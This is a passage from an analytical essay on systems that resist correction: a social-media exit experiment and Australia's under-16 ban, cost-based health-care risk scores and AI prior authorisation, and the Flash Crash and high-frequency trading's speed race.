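The researchers first wanted to know how much they would have to pay students to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. Survey respondents can name any figure, so economists attach real money to the answer. In the usual method, a participant names the lowest payment they would accept, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant deactivates the account and gets the full offer. A student who would really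 accept $59 but asks for $80 would miss out on an offer of $70, while one who asks for too little might have to give up the account for less than it is worth to them. Participants therefore do best by stating the lowest payment they would really accept.

On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

The researchers then asked students how they valued a plan to have students across the university deactivate their accounts together. Many no longer wanted any payment to deactivate. On average, users would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. About 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

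These answers look contradictory, but they compare different things. The first compares using TikTok with being the only one who does not. The second compares a campus on which everyone uses TikTok with one on which nobody does. If the situation in which everyone leaves counts as zero, the averages imply the following:

| Situation | Worth to a TikTok user | Worth to an Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
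| Everyone leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays | −$28 | −$10 |
| The user leaves alone | −$87 | −$57 |

A TikTok user who leaves alone goes from −$28 to −$87, and so demands $59 to leave. The app is worth having only because being without it while others have it is so unpleasant, and the $59 puts a dollar value on this form of social normalisation. In the earlier example of lock-in, other people's use made technology A better, whereas here it makes abstaining worse, which keeps users in place just as well but benefits nobody.

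The method has weaknesses. Students could easily imagine being the only person to leave TikTok, but they had to trust that researchers could remove it from a whole campus, and people answer more freely when they doubt their answers will have consequences. Some may also have wanted to express disapproval of social media, or thought their friends would be better off without it, in which case the $28 measures more than the harm of missing out. And people generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the $59 is probably too high. Correcting for this could lower that figure, but the bias cannot explain the main result, which is that so many users would pay to be rid of something they supposedly enjoy.

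The study's narrow question is a more serious limitation for conclusions about the American law. Students considered four weeks without one app on one campus, whereas a national ban would have been permanent and might have sent everyone to Instagram, where many would have been in a similar trap. A ban would also have affected shopkeepers and creators, who earned income from the app and were not in the sample.

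Despite these reservations, the experiment helps to explain why Congress heard so little from people who would have welcomed a closure. A creator who stood to lose a month's income had a much stronger reason to call than a student who would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. While the app remained available, that student used it every day and looked like any other satisfied user.

### Australia's age limit

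Australia has tried something close to the collective exit in the experiment, though only for children. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, initially applied the rule to ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and their parents face no penalty, and children may still watch videos on these platforms without an account.

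The chain of mechanisms set out at the beginning predicts that a large system should be easier to withdraw when the people who depend on it have no political voice. Children cannot vote, and about two-thirds of parents supported the law both before it started and three months later. The government brought the law into force on time, so it has already gone further than the US ban, which passed but was not enforced.

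Getting children off the platforms has been harder. According to Social Media Today, companies removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months. By June the government put the number above 5 million. Those totals are less impressive given that Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. As Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out, many people have several accounts, and the regulator's count did not show how many new ones children had opened.

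*Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, shortly before or around the start of the law and again in March and April 2026.

| Share of children or parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
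| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents who worried that their child would be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |

About 37 per cent of all the children had an account both times, or roughly seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 13 per cent lost all their accounts, but most of them went on using the platforms without one. Around three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same as before.

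Most of those who kept their accounts did not need elaborate tricks. Half said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. About 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12 per cent had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity document, and 7 per cent had used a VPN, a service that can make a phone appear to be in another country. One parent reported that face-scanning software had estimated that both children, aged 13 and 15, were over 16.

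The regulator blames the platforms for this. It also enforces the law against them, so it has some interest in that conclusion. iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026) reports that the companies have urged caution about the early data. But children are well placed to say whether an app has asked their age.

The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by about 4 points. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right about why people stay on a platform, the change in belief matters because an abstainer suffers less when abstaining seems more common. One child aged between 10 and 12 wrote that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". But parents were as worried as before about their own child being left out.

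These changes can't all be credited to the law, because the survey has no comparison group of children in a country without an age limit, and the eSafety Commissioner suspects that publicity about the ban did more to change beliefs than the removal of accounts did. Some changes were also unwelcome. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. Measures of sleep, self-esteem and distress stayed the same, roughly as one would expect when most children's habits had hardly changed.

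Other evidence is no more encouraging. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites a British Medical Journal study in which 85 per cent of a group aged 12 to 17 were still using restricted platforms. That figure is a weaker measure of compliance than it seems, because it includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed accounts, and children who only watch.

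The Australian government is trying to strengthen its social media age ban after learning that most of the law's targets can ignore it. This response is very different from the American government's, although the ban's weakness looks at first like another escape from an overseer. In June the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let the regulator demand documents from the companies and from the firms that check ages for them (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was using new powers to prepare a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

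On 3 and 4 November 2026, Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, and one from the online forum Reddit. Both argue that the law interferes with political communication, which the Australian constitution implicitly protects. The rights group originally had two 15-year-olds as plaintiffs, but removed them for fear that they would have to pay the government's legal costs if the case failed. One of them, Noah Jones, has since turned 16 and is no longer restricted by the law.

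## Health-care risk scores: a system meant to find the sickest that found the costliest

Few American patients know that their hospital or insurer has given them a risk score that helps decide who gets extra care. Vendors usually train these scores to predict what a patient will cost, but hospitals use them to measure how much help the patient needs. In 2019 researchers showed that one of the most widely used products ranked sick Black patients below healthier White ones. The vendor confirmed this, and a trial repair removed most of the bias, but cost-based scores were still common five years later. Software now also helps decide whether insurers pay for treatment at all, and this has met much more resistance.

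### How hospitals choose patients for extra help

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. But nobody can see how the same patient would fare both with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need.

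Insurance databases record what patients cost but not how much care they will need, and sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), hospitals had started using these tools to cope with contracts that shifted some of the financial risk of treating patients from insurers to hospitals. Such contracts also gave hospitals a financial reason to predict which patients would be expensive, whatever they thought about fairness.

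The product in the 2019 study was Impact Pro. Its seller, Optum, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest American health insurer.

### What the 2019 study found

Outsiders can rarely see what data goes into a risk score, what the score is trained to predict and what score each patient receives. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could see all three and compare them with medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, all covered by risk contracts between 2013 and 2015.

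The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who received some background information and considered whether to enrol them. The software did not use race as an input.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

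To see how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real forecast would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have.

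The score forecast costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, but insurance does not give people transport, time off work or a doctor they trust. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

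### Two equally ill patients

Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, heart failure and high blood pressure. One lives near a clinic and can easily take a morning off, while the other has no car and loses wages for every appointment. The software predicts next year's cost as $1,000 plus 80 per cent of last year's, and the hospital enrols anyone whose predicted cost is above $6,000. These figures are invented.

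| Last year's care | Patient with easy access | Patient with poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and specialist visits | $3,000 | $800 |
| Tests | $1,000 | $200 |
| Medicines | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Emergency visits | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Predicted cost next year | $6,600 | $4,200 |
| Enrolled | Yes | No |

If nothing changes, both predictions will be about right, and anyone who checks the software against the bills will conclude that it works. At about $1,333 per illness, the second patient would need five illnesses to qualify, while the first qualified with three. The second patient, who has poor access to care, would probably also gain more from a nurse who arranges appointments.

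### What changes when the software predicts something else

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target, the quantity a model learns to predict. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic illnesses that year. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

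| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a hospital that cared only about money had a good reason to change the model's target from total cost. Total cost is the right target for forecasting all spending, but care management can't prevent most of that spending, because a patient who needs an expensive cancer drug will still need it after a nurse calls. The savings come mainly from preventing emergencies. Patients selected by the model trained on illness had nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total cost. Patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost had more,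 and a larger share of them were Black than in the total-cost group.

Doctors were supposed to correct the score's mistakes but corrected few of them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

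The study does not show how many people became sicker because they missed a place.

### How the fault spread without anyone noticing

A vendor's choice of target affects more patients than one doctor's bias does, because it applies at every hospital that buys the product. The often-cited figure of about 200 million Americans a year is an industry estimate for the whole class of risk-prediction tools, not the number of people Impact Pro scored or harmed. Most of these tools had the same design, however. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, so a biased score could rate very well.

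The doctors who used the scores were unlikely to notice the problem, because a doctor can see that one patient's score looks low, but not that scores are too low for thousands of similar patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

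The vendor had data from many hospitals, but each buyer had only its own. That could still be enough to find the fault, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with one hospital's patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, published in October 2026, argues that the hospital should have compared enrolment with clinical need before using the score. That seems right for a large academic hospital, though a small one might have lacked the staff or the data.

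Hospitals had little reason to check whether the score was missing sicker patients. Once they had signed contracts based on spending and hired nurses for a fixed number of places, they could use the score to fill those places with people who really were ill. Patients who missed out received no refusal letter and had nothing to appeal.

### What the vendor and regulators did

The researchers contacted Optum after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then used the same data and training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The researchers kept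 working with Optum without pay, hoping to put a better target into a later version.

UnitedHealth was less apologetic in public, saying the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in people's care for doctors to address. This fairly describes the wider product, but it does not justify ranking patients for a care programme by cost.

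On 25 October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The insurance regulator issued guidance on AI in July 2024, but it concerns underwriting (whom to insure) and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the heads of large insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, told private plans in 2024 to check their software for bias before using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*.

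None of this ended the use of cost as a target. Obermeyer told the Senate in written testimony (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024) that the senators' letters had had a great impact but that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He did not say whether Impact Pro was one of them. He added that many vendors still described cost forecasts as forecasts of "health risks" or "health needs". *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a statistical paper from the same year, also describes care-management scores as often designed to predict spending. In October 2025 a trade magazine praised newer AI models for doing better at identifying high-cost patients, the task that had caused the bias. The models found 41 per cent of these patients, compared with 29 per cent for older methods (Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care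 Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely*, 2025).

### Dependence or inattention

Until 2019, the target almost certainly went uncorrected because of inattention. Hospitals depended on some way to choose patients, but they did not need this target, and a different one would have served even their budgets better. Changing it required no new data or method. UnitedHealth defended its product, but nobody seems to have warned that changing the target would hurt hospitals. Mozilla, by contrast, gave Judge Mehta such a warning about Google's payments.

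Inattention is a weaker excuse for leaving the scores unchanged after a well-known study in *Science*, letters from senators and a demand from New York. To change them, a vendor has to test a new target and persuade its customers to trust it, and if the number of places stays the same, every sicker patient who gets one takes it from somebody else. These obstacles look moderate, though only the vendors and hospitals know how large they would be. Probably more important, nobody faced much of a penalty for leaving the scores alone. Hospitals and insurers are held accountable for what they spend, and the patients who would have gained did not know they had missed anything.

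The case is therefore a poor example of escape, which requires a correction to be too expensive. It looks more like neglect, with a dispute about what the operator intended. If Optum sold a forecast of cost, as UnitedHealth maintained, the software worked as intended and hospitals used it for the wrong purpose. To prevent this confusion, Obermeyer suggested that public insurance programmes should bar developers from saying that an algorithm predicts need when it predicts cost, and should test its forecasts on independent data. Buyers could still choose a cost score, but they would know that it was one.

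### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Patients do notice when an insurer refuses to pay. Many people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, choose to get their coverage through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. These plans rely heavily on prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. In 2023 they made nearly 50 million prior-authorisation decisions, while traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, made fewer than 400,000.

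naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. The insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

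The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are very weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed. The figures do suggest that hardly anyone was checking the denials.

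Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also describes naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023. Staff were to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, or risk discipline. Even if this applied to an average over many patients, an employee who allowed one person ten extra days would have had to cut ten days from other patients' stays. A forecast that staff enforce this way will also look accurate, because they have made the stays match it.

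UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria. The internal documents matter because the written policy can match this account while a staff target gives the forecast most of the influence. CMS allows software to assist with these decisions, but in February 2024 it told insurers that they remain responsible for making sure the software follows the rules, as Becker's reported in *Medicare Advantage AI under more fire in Washington*.

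### WISeR: prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients in traditional Medicare there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

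The agency has a reasonable case for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a motive to order too many. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted, and it chose services it considered vulnerable to fraud or of little value to patients. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS also says that clinicians decide whether to recommend non-payment and that the trial does not change what Medicare covers.

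The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they receive a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and it earns less if it scores badly on quality. But patients in Medicare Advantage appeal only about 12 per cent of denials. If patients under WISeR appealed as rarely, a company that wrongly denied 100 requests and lost every appeal would still be paid for about 88 of them. The quality scores and the clinicians' reviews would have to prevent the wrongful denials that patients don't appeal. Nobody has shown that any company denies requests to earn more, but the appeal rule alone does little to discourage this.

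So far the best-documented failures are administrative. Within three months, CMS was complaining to four of the six companies, according to letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no letters at all. CMS also questioned a pattern of denials in Washington and threatened to withhold money from the Ohio company because its website was late. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company blamed a rushed start. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

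The letters do not show that anyone lost necessary treatment. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages contains reports of patient harm and widespread delays and denials.

CMS can still demand repairs to these problems in its new programme, so WISeR has not escaped its control. Congress's control is less certain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme for review before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had already approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the programme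 running.

That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the money. CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031 and may add more companies, regions and services. If Hughes was right that society has most influence over a system while it is young, ending WISeR now should be much easier than in five years, when the companies will have more staff and revenue to protect and doctors' offices will have hired people to deal with them.

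## Automated trading: a market whose behaviour no participant chose

Nobody can control the stock market the way CMS can shut down WISeR or UnitedHealth could have changed what Impact Pro predicted. A trading firm can switch off its own programs, an exchange can change its own rules, and regulators can overrule both, but prices result from thousands of programs reacting to one another. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, those reactions made American share prices fall steeply and then recover most of the loss, all in about half an hour. A slower, longer-lasting problem is that trading firms spend heavily to react a few millionths of a second sooner than their rivals, although they would save money if they all stopped.

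### How computers replaced human market makers

An investor who wants to sell a share at once needs somebody ready to buy it. Firms called market makers provide this service by constantly quoting two prices, say $20.00 to buy and $20.02 to sell. They earn the two-cent difference, called the spread, but can lose money if the share's value changes before they can change their quotes.

Trading in shares, futures, currencies and government bonds is now almost entirely electronic, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. As recently as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most of it. A program can watch many markets at once and correct its quotes sooner than a person could read them, so it can offer a narrower spread. Judge Walker (2022), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*,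 describes American rules from 2005 that stop an exchange from completing most trades at a worse price than the best one displayed on any other exchange. So exchanges have to track one another's prices continuously.

Investors could not easily go back to human market makers. They depend on automated ones most in options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) notes in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a ruling on the trading firm's second lawsuit, that American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and similar securities but about 1.5 million options. Market makers supply more than 99 per cent of the orders and quotes in options. When the price of one share changes, they may have to reprice hundreds or thousands of options, which people could not do in time.

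The main defence of automated trading is that it made trading cheaper, and the evidence is good. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticise the speed race, accept that the move from people to computers clearly and measurably reduced trading costs, but they say most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms later went from competing over thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. The fall in costs therefore strongly supports using computers but gives little reason to make them ever faster.

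### The Flash Crash

Investors were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, cites a New York Times article that named the seller as Waddell & Reed.

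Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. On 30 September 2010 they published their main findings, which are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They reported that the company's selling program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

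The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is usually reasonable, because heavy trading tends to mean that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Suppose a trading firm buys 1,000 contracts from the fund, and the contracts are then resold ten times in a minute. Volume rises by another 10,000 contracts, though no buyer who wants to keep them has yet appeared. A seller following a 9 per cent rule responds by selling another 900.

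According to the official findings, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold few positions for long) at first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold, then started to sell. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The investigators compared this to a game of hot potato. Other buyers had mostly withdrawn, and the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

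At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds, as it does when the next trades would move the price too far. Sellers eased off, buyers came back, and prices soon recovered. The mutual fund's program kept selling for about six minutes while prices rose, so its selling cannot by itself explain the collapse.

Meanwhile the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved strangely, and staff needed time to check whether the data were wrong. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no real quotes. Orders then met placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted far from the market price and never expected anyone to use, and some shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away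 from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. At its lowest, the Dow Jones average was about 9 per cent below where it had started the day. By three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels.

CME disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, quotes CME's reply that the fund made less than 5 per cent of the sales during one part of the episode. CME Group (2010) also said that its own markets had worked properly throughout, which it had an interest in saying. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the other sales came from firms passing on contracts they had just bought, while the fund had a very large amount to sell and did not intend to buy it back straight away. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced by the hot-potato account either.

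In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had placed large E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash, and the CFTC said they had contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was later sentenced to a year of home confinement. But he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it. They put more weight on the mutual fund's order and the state of the market when it arrived.

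In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found from the CFTC's trading records that high-frequency traders did not start the crash or change their usual way of trading when prices collapsed. That way of trading still made the crash worse, because they sold ahead of slower traders when prices were about to fall, whereas on an ordinary day somebody else would have bought.

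The crash is a poor example of escape because it ended quickly and nobody chose to tolerate it. But it does show how a market can malfunction when most of its programs are working as designed. A review of the fund's program alone would probably have missed the danger, which came from the combination of its volume rule and other firms' quick reselling.

### What circuit breakers have achieved

The five-second pause was good evidence for circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. CME recommended that other exchanges adopt similar controls. Within weeks, American regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with limits on how far a share's price can move from its recent average. They also banned the placeholder quotes and tightened an older rule for the whole market. Trading in American shares now normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500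 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close.

The whole-market rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt, but the index still fell 12 per cent on 16 March. The rule exists only to give investors time to think, and they had good reason to sell, so the fall does not mean the rule failed. More recently, South Korean trading stopped twice during a sharp sell-off in AI and technology shares, as The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reported.

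Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and market makers found it hard to price a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall, and investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

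These episodes suggest that a brief pause works best when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. Nobody can rerun the same day without the pause, so the evidence rests mostly on judgments about what would otherwise have happened. Circuit breakers also do not address the speed race, which takes place mainly while prices look normal.

### Why sensible firms race

Suppose a share is on offer at $10.00 on several exchanges and its price rises to $10.01 on one of them. For a moment, the market makers' offers on the other exchanges are out of date. Fast traders try to buy at $10.00 before the market makers can cancel, so that they can resell at $10.01. This is called latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. Traders need no secret information or judgement about what the company is worth, because the new price is public and the profit goes to whoever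 acts on it first.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for speed on the way exchanges process orders. Exchanges accept messages at any instant and process them one at a time, in order of arrival. This made sense on a trading floor, where nobody could tell which of two people had shouted a microsecond earlier. Computers can detect that difference, so even if every firm gets the news simultaneously and has identical equipment, one of them comes first and makes a profit. Market makers know that fast traders will regularly trade at their outdated quotes before they can change them, so they quote wider spreads or offer fewer shares.

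No firm can end the race for speed by becoming the fastest. Cramton and colleagues studied price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. From 2005 to 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed. They estimated that this one kind of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

A simplified case with two firms and invented numbers shows why both keep spending. Suppose the races are worth $100 million a year, and a faster connection costs $30 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, each wins half the races, but if one has a faster connection, it wins them all.

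| | Firm B keeps its old connection | Firm B buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its old connection | A earns $50 million, B earns $50 million | A earns nothing, B earns $70 million |
| Firm A buys the faster one | A earns $70 million, B earns nothing | A earns $20 million, B earns $20 million |

If B doesn't buy the connection, A earns $70 million by buying it instead of $50 million. If B does, A earns $20 million by buying it instead of nothing. The same is true of B, so both buy it, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if neither had. Neither gains a speed advantage over the other, and they face the same choice when somebody offers an even faster connection.

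Like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, the firms would benefit from stopping together. But investors lose $100 million in all four cases, so an agreement between the firms would not help them. Investors would gain only from a change that removed the prize.

The spending does bring prices on different exchanges into line sooner, which was useful when they could differ for minutes. It is hard to think of anyone outside the race who benefits from having them match a few millionths of a second earlier.

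### What the race costs

For years nobody could measure the races properly, because the usual market records leave out failed attempts. If two firms try to buy the same shares, the records show only the faster firm's purchase. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's financial regulator, obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the failed attempts. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

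Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived second but small random delays inside the exchange let it through first. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of all trading in those shares.

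Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They did four-fifths of the trading against outdated quotes, while other participants had posted more than half of those quotes. So money flowed from the rest of the market to these six firms, though they also took money from each other.

The researchers put the cost for trades outside the races at about 0.005 per cent, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. They agree that ordinary households need not worry about this when planning their savings. But the total cost of trading is also small, and they calculate that removing the races would reduce it by 17 per cent, which matters to a pension fund that trades billions. They estimate the sums at stake at about £60 million a year in Britain and, very roughly, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

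The researchers extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and their alternative assumptions give anything from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Rosenbaum's opinion states as fact that investors lose more than $5 billion each year, which is more certain than the evidence allows. The London results are much harder to dismiss. Latency arbitrage accounts for a fifth of the trading in that market, so it is difficult to maintain that widespread latency arbitrage is "a myth", as a lobbyist for high-frequency traders once did.

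### Auctions instead of races

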